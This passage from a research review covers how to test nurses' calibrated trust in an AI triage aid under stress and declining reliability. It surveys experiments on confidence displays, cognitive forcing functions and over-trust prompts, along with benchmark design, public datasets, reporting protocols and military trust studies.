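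*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar benefit from showing the aid's reasoning in a related experiment, but labelling the advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident didn't improve accuracy. That conflicts with the benefit Behzad and colleagues found for confidence scores, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a score which helped on one task will help on another.

### Making people think before they accept

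Other designs change when people see the advice, or what they must do before using it. These steps, called *cognitive forcing functions*, interrupt a quick judgment so that the person has to reason about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI advice. Spillner and colleagues failed to reproduce its result. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and then chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right on 75% of meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking, giving their own answer, or waiting 30 seconds.

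| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Extra step before advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The extra steps reduced acceptance of wrong advice but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and people's accuracy on those meals rose by 19 points. The overall figures imply that accuracy on the remaining meals, where the advice was right, fell from about 72% to 67%.

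The same figures suggest that, if people's behaviour stayed the same, the steps would lead to about three fewer correct decisions per 100 while the aid was right 90% of the time, and about five more once it fell to 60%. Whether the steps are worthwhile depends on how long the aid's reliability stays low and how serious each kind of mistake is.

People who enjoy effortful thinking also got most of the benefit. Among the others, the improvement on meals where the AI's advice was wrong was small and not significant. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants. In that study, three such steps failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, again particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A hospital should therefore check how the effect varies between nurses as well as the average effect.

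*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to a language model's advice. One added a reminder to verify the information, another highlighted uncertain words, and the third left out the final answer so people had to work it out from the reasoning. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave each answer before and after seeing advice, which was equally likely to be good or bad.

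On the logic questions, highlighting helped people reject wrong advice, and so did leaving out the answer. Both designs also seemed to make people accept right advice less often, though that change wasn't significant. Only the reminder helped people both reject wrong advice and accept right advice, and it didn't do so on the bean task. People also took much longer when the answer was left out, which would be a serious drawback in a full waiting room. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes, so its success on two questions is weak evidence that it would still work on a nurse's hundredth patient.

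They summarised the trade-off by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. This ratio can rise simply because people become warier of all advice. It would rise from 1.5 to 1.8 for the clinicians in the earlier example, who became warier but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Testers should report both rates alongside any ratio.

### Prompts when a drone's reliability drops

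A prompt on every case slows people down even when they are relying on the AI sensibly. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested prompts that appeared only when someone seemed to be trusting the system too much. This early experiment combined the prompts with a planned drop in the AI's reliability.

Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and inspected checkpoints for potholes. At each one, they could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability. Participants never learned the correct answers.

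The software looked for over-trust by checking two conditions:

*P*(trust) > *P*(self-estimate) and *P*(manual) > *P*(auto)

The first condition is that the person thinks the drone is more accurate than they are. This can't be observed directly, so the software inferred it when the person chose automatic inspection. The second is that the person is actually more accurate than the drone. The software checked this by comparing estimates of both accuracies. To avoid reacting to a single choice, it showed a prompt only if both conditions held at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two.

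Four groups got different prompts, and a fifth got none.

| Prompt | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, bad weather | Correct, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without prompts, manual inspection rose only from 15% to 22%, which wasn't significant, even though people could hear the storm and see that the indicator had fallen. All four prompted groups inspected significantly more by hand after the weather changed, and the written message worked best. Okamura and Yamada suggest that it helped by referring to the person's choice, whereas the other prompts only signalled that something was wrong.

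Automatic inspection was faster, so some people may have chosen it to save time rather than because they trusted it. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. By the researchers' estimates of how long each step took, a participant could have inspected 14 of them by hand and still finished. The time limit doesn't explain why people without prompts inspected so few by hand in the storm.

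Manual inspections in bad weather were right between 85% and 90% of the time, so even the group with the written message scored well below what its members could have achieved. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the five groups, but the written-message group was significantly better than the group without prompts at telling potholes from sound road. The analysis left out 78 of the 194 people who started, mostly because they flew off course, leaving only 18 to 29 in each group. If the prompts affected who finished, the comparison could be biased.

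The larger problem for a hospital is that the software needs an accurate measure of the AI's reliability. Okamura and Yamada set the reliability themselves, so the prompts appeared only when the drone was worse than the person. A triage aid would have to estimate its accuracy from doctors' later assessments. If the estimate were late, nurses would get no prompt when they needed one, and if it were too low, the prompts would steer them away from good advice. A fair test should include these errors and count how often they lead nurses to reject correct advice.

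For decision support, the rule should also count only the disagreements in which the nurse switches to the aid's answer. If the nurse is right on 80% of older patients and the aid on 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the nurse is right in about 73% of their disagreements. Repeated switching would therefore be a reasonable trigger.

### Designs that have faced a failing AI or stress

| Design | Experiment | AI's reliability | Stress |
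|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, confidence or similar-case accuracy | Behzad and colleagues | Stable | None added |
| Confidence labels | Fregosi and colleagues | Stable | None added |
| Uncertainty by answer, step or word | Villavicencio and colleagues | Stable | None added |
| Reminder, highlighting or missing answer | Bo and colleagues | Stable | None added |
| Clicking, answering first or waiting | *To Trust or to Think* | Stable | None added |
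| More detail about the calculation | Gegoff and colleagues | Two levels, stable for each person | Same time limit for everyone |
| Answering first | Swaroop and colleagues | Stable | Time pressure varied |
| Explanations | Haduong and Smith | Stable | Time and money pressure varied |
| Prompts after signs of over-trust | Okamura and Yamada | Dropped during the test | Same time limit for everyone, with no check on stress |

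None of these experiments compared designs under both a drop in reliability and a stressor that the researchers varied and checked. Most took place in calm, stable conditions. Their rankings of the designs might not hold on a busy shift, when a nurse may not have time to read a detailed display and may dismiss a prompt without reading it.

A hospital choosing between two displays can fill this gap without running every combination. It can give each display to a separate group of nurses, put both groups under the pressure of a busy shift, and let the aid get worse partway through. Decisions before the drop show how much each display helps, and later decisions show how well it protects patients from bad advice. The hospital needs calm groups only if it also wants to know how much of any failure is due to the pressure. Before the test, the hospital should also decide how much benefit from good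 advice it would give up for better protection.

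## Shared datasets, benchmarks and standards

Suppose one hospital finds that a new display cuts nurses' acceptance of wrong triage advice from 30% to 20%, and another hospital reports the same improvement for a rival display. Nobody can tell which display is better unless the two tests were alike. Machine-learning researchers avoid this problem by using benchmarks, which test every model on the same questions and score the answers by the same rules. A benchmark for people using an AI would have to standardize much more than the questions and the scoring.

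| What to fix | In the triage test | What can go wrong if testers vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Past patients whose urgency a panel of doctors has agreed on | One hospital's patients are easier to sort |
| Advice | The exact recommendation for each patient | Wrong advice is more obvious in one test |
| Error schedule | Which recommendations are wrong, and when the aid gets worse | A longer good run makes the decline harder to notice |
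| Stressor | One patient every five minutes, with a check that nurses felt hurried | "Busy" means different things in different hospitals |
| Instructions | What nurses hear about the aid, and when they learn outcomes | Nurses who had a warning look more alert |
| Measures | Counts of first answers, advice and final decisions | Over-reliance rates have different denominators |
| Participant pool | Nurses with at least a year's experience | A difference in skill looks like a difference between displays |

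Only the display should vary, so if it shows confidence scores, the benchmark should supply those too. Otherwise, a vendor who knew the answers could give every wrong recommendation a low score.

### Why people are harder to benchmark than models

The planned decline in the aid's reliability can surprise each nurse only once, because a nurse who has taken the triage test will remember that the aid gets worse for patients over 75. Developers testing a model can reuse the same questions because they can reset the model after each run. Varying which group the aid fails for would help a little, but a nurse who has taken the test before would still expect the aid to fail for some group.

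Vendors could also learn how a benchmark's aid fails and design their displays around it. If the aid always fails on older patients, a vendor could add a permanent warning about older patients. The display would score well but would not help when a real aid started to fail on pregnant women. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) discusses this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in the context of policies that set numerical targets. The benchmark's organisers could reduce the problem by choosing the affected group at random for each test and keeping the choice secret.

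Differences between samples can also distort results. Suppose two laboratories test the same display. In both, participants switch from a right answer to the aid's wrong one 40% of the time, and always keep their own answer when the aid agrees with it. Without the aid, participants are right on 80% of patients in one laboratory and 65% in the other, and their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. The stronger group will accept 52% of wrong recommendations and the weaker group 61%, even though the display affects both groups in the same way.

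Measuring unaided accuracy would reveal this difference, but the groups might also differ in training or in their attitude to AI. A safer method is for each laboratory to also test a reference group with a plain display supplied by the benchmark, then report how much better participants did with the new display. However, comparing two displays this way takes four groups instead of two, and each must be twice as large to give the same precision. In the earlier example, the 160 nurses needed to compare two displays directly would become 640. Even then, the comparison could mislead if a display helps skilled nurses more than unskilled ones.

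The AI that the benchmark imitates will also go out of date. Keeping the same recommendations makes results comparable over the years, but a newer AI may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Replacing the mistakes keeps the test realistic, but new results can then no longer be compared directly with older ones. The organisers could link the two versions by randomly assigning nurses from one pool to the old or the new version, with the same display. The difference between the groups' results would show how much harder the new version is.

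### How earlier studies measured calibration

Past research offers no agreed measure to build on. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers that tested ways of calibrating people's trust. They found three main approaches to measuring the result:

- **Comparing groups.** Most commonly, researchers checked whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. But people who expect 99% accuracy from an aid that is right 90% of the time, and 85% from one that is right 60% of the time, would pass this check while overestimating both.
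- **Correlating trust with reliability.** Suppose four aids are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and people expect 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The correlation is perfect, but people's expectations fall by 20 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy.
- **Comparing behaviour with an ideal.** Jensen and colleagues asked people to find dangerous vehicles in images, either by checking each image themselves or by delegating it to an aid. The researchers worked out how many images people should delegate and treated a higher number as over-trust. This is the closest of the three to the triage requirement, but people may delegate to save effort rather than because they trust the aid.

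Only 18 of the papers included a behavioural measure of the last kind. The planned changes in reliability also varied widely. In one study the aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then zero. In another it fell from 100% to 80% for some people and rose from 60% to 80% for others. To compare how well participants adapted in different studies, researchers would have to separate the effect of the reliability schedule from differences between the participants.

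Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies, and only two of the papers they reviewed were about medicine. Many other medical papers didn't qualify because they tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do. The search ended in November 2022, so the review doesn't describe current practice.

### Five public datasets

Shared data lets researchers check each other's calculations and try new scores on old decisions, but it can't make new tests comparable. Liu searched for public datasets that recorded people's decisions around AI advice along with the right answers, and used five, with 1,074 participants in total. Liu excluded a fact-checking dataset because its repository was under embargo. The search was targeted and ran through August 2026, so other suitable datasets may exist.

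| Dataset | Participants | What it records | What it lacks for the triage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 people who knew the rules | 30 puzzles, with a change in the AI's accuracy after the twentieth | A group whose AI stayed equally accurate |
| Art | 244 non-experts | 24 judgments, five of them with wrong advice | A lasting change in reliability |
| Dermatology | 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience | 24 diagnoses, five of them with wrong advice | A lasting change in reliability |
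| Trip planning | 258 online volunteers | Plans at three levels of complexity and with two kinds of uncertainty | A lasting change in reliability, and professional participants |
| Logical reasoning | 249 online volunteers | Two batches of problems, with a tutorial or explanations for some people | A lasting change in reliability, and professional participants |

Chong and colleagues' chess data are on Mendeley Data. Küper and colleagues' art and dermatology data are on the Open Science Framework. The trip-planning data from Salimzadeh and colleagues and the logical-reasoning data from He and colleagues are on 4TU.ResearchData.

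Liu doesn't report that any of the five studies added time pressure, fatigue or another stressor. Liu uses "stress test" to mean making the AI unreliable, not putting the person under pressure. The original papers may mention a time limit or other stressor that Liu left out, so anyone who plans to use the data as a comparison without stress should check those papers.

Before calculating new scores, Liu checked that the files reproduced results from the original studies. The art and dermatology files matched the published accuracy and reliance figures exactly, so testers can use these datasets to check their own scoring software before recruiting participants.

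Testers planning a study could also use the dermatology responses to calculate how strongly one person's reactions to wrong advice resemble each other. They could use that figure instead of the 0.2 assumed in the earlier 60-clinician example until a pilot provides a better one.

### Liu's reporting protocol

Liu recommends reporting six elements of any test in which an AI becomes unreliable. They are a reasonable first draft of a shared protocol.

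| Element | Possible entry for the triage test |
|---|---|
| Protected function: what should survive the AI's failure | Correct sorting of patients over 75 |
| Baseline | Nurses' accuracy without the aid, or with it before the decline |
| AI challenge | Accuracy for these patients falls from 90% to 60% without warning |
| Observation window | The four hours allowed for adjustment, then the rest of the session |
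| Process measures | Trust, confidence, switching and decision times |
| Normal-condition outcome | Correct decisions while the aid works well |

Liu argues that readers may draw false comparisons from a score such as "80% of performance preserved" if they don't know how the tester produced it. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu's list of five elements omits the outcome under normal conditions. A shared protocol should keep that outcome, to catch displays that merely discourage nurses from using the aid.

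For a test like the triage one, the list should also include the stressor, the check that it worked, who took part, what they knew about the aid, when they learned outcomes, and how many wrong recommendations they saw in each period. Testers should also report their rules for excluding people, because a different cutoff could produce a different average from the same data. For example, when Liu calculated scores for individual chess players, two of the 50 whose AI got worse were excluded because their earlier performance was below a cutoff of 30%.

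The evidence for the protocol is limited. Liu, its sole author, only reanalysed existing studies. Liu also looked at the datasets while developing the method, so its success on them is weaker evidence than success on new data would be. The reanalysis can't show whether the same person would get a similar score on a second test, or whether two laboratories would rank the same displays in the same order. A benchmark needs both kinds of consistency, so a sensible next step would be for several laboratories to run one small test from the same written protocol.

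### The defence centre and its soldier studies

The US Department of Defense and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023, according to the university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* describes it as a pilot. In April 2024 the university said that no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. CaTE aimed to develop standards and measures, and to help the department check that AI systems are safe and reliable before people use them in critical situations.

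CaTE published a guidebook in April 2025 on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. The guidebook also covers operators' trust. Its advice may not apply to decision support, because an autonomous weapon can act without waiting for a person to accept its recommendation.

For CaTE, an Army laboratory studied soldiers' trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events, from table-top games to live fire, with 114 soldiers.

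| Event | Soldiers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 | They planned attacks without robots, then with the robots the Army might have in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstrations | 10 | They handled the equipment, watched live drops and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | They used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot while researchers measured performance and reliance |
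| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | They tried new systems in mock battles, by day and night, over three weeks |
| Engineering event | 23 | They used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning systems in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Eighteen dropped training rounds from drones, and six trained with an armed four-legged robot |

Mezzacappa and colleagues used the early events to make the virtual environment realistic, copying the terrain from the war game and including mistakes that soldiers and machines had made in the exercises. A hospital could similarly base a simulated shift on a real one, including the aid's real errors and the usual interruptions.

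Testers also need simulation because they can't schedule the realistic failures that happen in live exercises or repeat them for another group. At the live-fire event, the researchers put the 18 drone users into three groups whose drones performed with varying success, which could have revealed how trust changes with reliability. But the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The armed robot also malfunctioned, so only four of its six users could adjust its aim and complete a round of practice.

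The laboratory also wrote its own trust questionnaire, because researchers had validated existing ones mainly with civilians or with young military personnel who had little operational experience. Soldiers used it to compare an AI with a "battle buddy" on tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding attacks on their own side.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer similarly. In a good trust questionnaire, each group should correspond to a recognisable part of trust. Three of the four groups made some sense. They concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained questions that expressed trust but counted negatively towards it.

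Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust. They suspect that some questions were confusing or asked about two things at once. The analysis also covered only three events with 67 soldiers in total, a small sample for this method. A vendor that used the questionnaire to claim its weapon had earned soldiers' trust would therefore have weak evidence. The researchers plan to use what they learned to improve later versions.

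Mezzacappa and colleagues' paper is an overview of unfinished work, and it doesn't report whether soldiers' trust matched the systems' performance. They were relying on future funding to finish interpreting the data. CaTE's work continued until at least August 2025, when Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues published *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI*, which advises developers on preparing the data they use to build AI systems. It is unclear whether the centre is still active in late 2026.

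Separately from CaTE, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to measure users' trust across operating conditions and compare it with the system's performance. It also advises them to measure workload in normal and unusual conditions, and to assess training with representative users instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. This is good advice for hospitals too, but the guidebook sets no limit on how far trust may depart from performance.

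The department's guidebook on autonomous systems adds that tests should account for operators' stress, workload and fatigue. But it acknowledges that the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature. It also excludes decision aids that don't physically act, so it wouldn't cover a triage aid, even one used by Army medics.

### Rating the evidence about a system

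A standard can also cover what developers know about their system. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert familiar with an AI rate the evidence about it for a particular task. The expert gives a level from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive) in each of five areas, and a system must meet every requirement of a level to reach it. Steinmetz and colleagues rated ChatGPT, running the now outdated GPT-4, for answering questions about nuclear science, and PhaseNet, which detects earthquake waves in sensor recordings.

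| Area | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

PhaseNet's performance rating of 3 means that researchers have measured its accuracy on the task and estimated the uncertainty. It doesn't mean that the accuracy is high. A triage aid that is right on 60% of patients could get the same rating as one that is right on 95%, if the vendor had studied both equally well.

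The ratings also reveal little about what users do. An aid could earn a 3 for performance even if nurses accepted every wrong recommendation. Level 3 for usability requires testing with an established method, but the test may show only that nurses can operate the aid easily. Level 4 for performance requires measuring how well people do their own task with the system, and level 4 for transparency requires testing with users. Steinmetz and colleagues consider level 4 aspirational for most systems.

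They hope that seeing the ratings will help users calibrate their trust, but they don't report testing this. The triage test could check it by showing the ratings to half of the nurses. The planned decline would be particularly informative, because a rating stays the same until an expert revises it, so it might reassure nurses about an aid that had just got worse. The model is probably more useful before the test, as a checklist of what the hospital should ask the vendor. Without good evidence of the aid's accuracy for each group of patients, the tester has nothing to compare with nurses' expectations.

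Some broader evaluations do include people. In a pilot called ARIA 0.1, the US standards agency NIST (2025) combined tests of AI models, deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and field testing. The results included expert judgments and the perceptions of people who tried the systems. Perceptions are useful, but meeting the triage requirement also takes a record of whether people followed wrong advice.

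ISO 9241-11, an international standard quoted by Steinmetz and colleagues, defines usability in terms of specified users, goals and context. A standard for calibrated trust could specify the same things, along with the change in reliability, the stressor and the limits on both kinds of error. The European bodies now writing standards for the AI Act could take this approach to human oversight.

### What simulated users can replace

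Each nurse can be surprised only once, so testers have good reason to try a benchmark on simulated users first. A simulated user can be a program that follows a set rule, such as "switch to the aid's answer in 40% of disagreements", or a language model told to act like a nurse.

Simple programs can reveal flaws in the test itself. A tester can run one program that always follows the aid and another that always ignores it, and confirm that both fail. A third program could use only irrelevant details, such as the length of each explanation, to predict which recommendations are wrong. If it succeeds, nurses might spot the wrong recommendations the same way, without thinking about the patient.

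Simulation can also reveal errors in the analysis. Under the earlier pass rule, 60 clinicians each see ten wrong recommendations, and the upper end of the 95% interval for their acceptance rate must be below 20%. If simulated clinicians accept exactly 20% on average, they should rarely pass. An analysis that treats all 600 decisions as independent will pass about 3% of simulated tests when the decisions really are independent, but about 13% when the correlation within each clinician is 0.2. The tester can find and correct this error without using any real participants.

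But a simulated user can't show how real nurses behave under conditions its designer has never observed. A program built from calm nurses' decisions would predict the same results for a busy shift, unless its designer guessed how pressure would change their behaviour. The test is meant to measure that change, so the designer's guess can't replace testing real nurses.

A language model can produce realistic answers without a fixed rule, but it might reproduce the results of a famous experiment because its training data described the experiment. It also doesn't get tired, and if a tester prompts it to act tired, its answers may reflect how people write about tiredness rather than how tired nurses decide. Before relying on the model, the tester should compare its predictions with unpublished results from real nurses, including busy nurses whose aid became less reliable. Even a good match would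 justify using the model only to choose which displays to test, because a pass has to be based on tests with the people who will use the aid.
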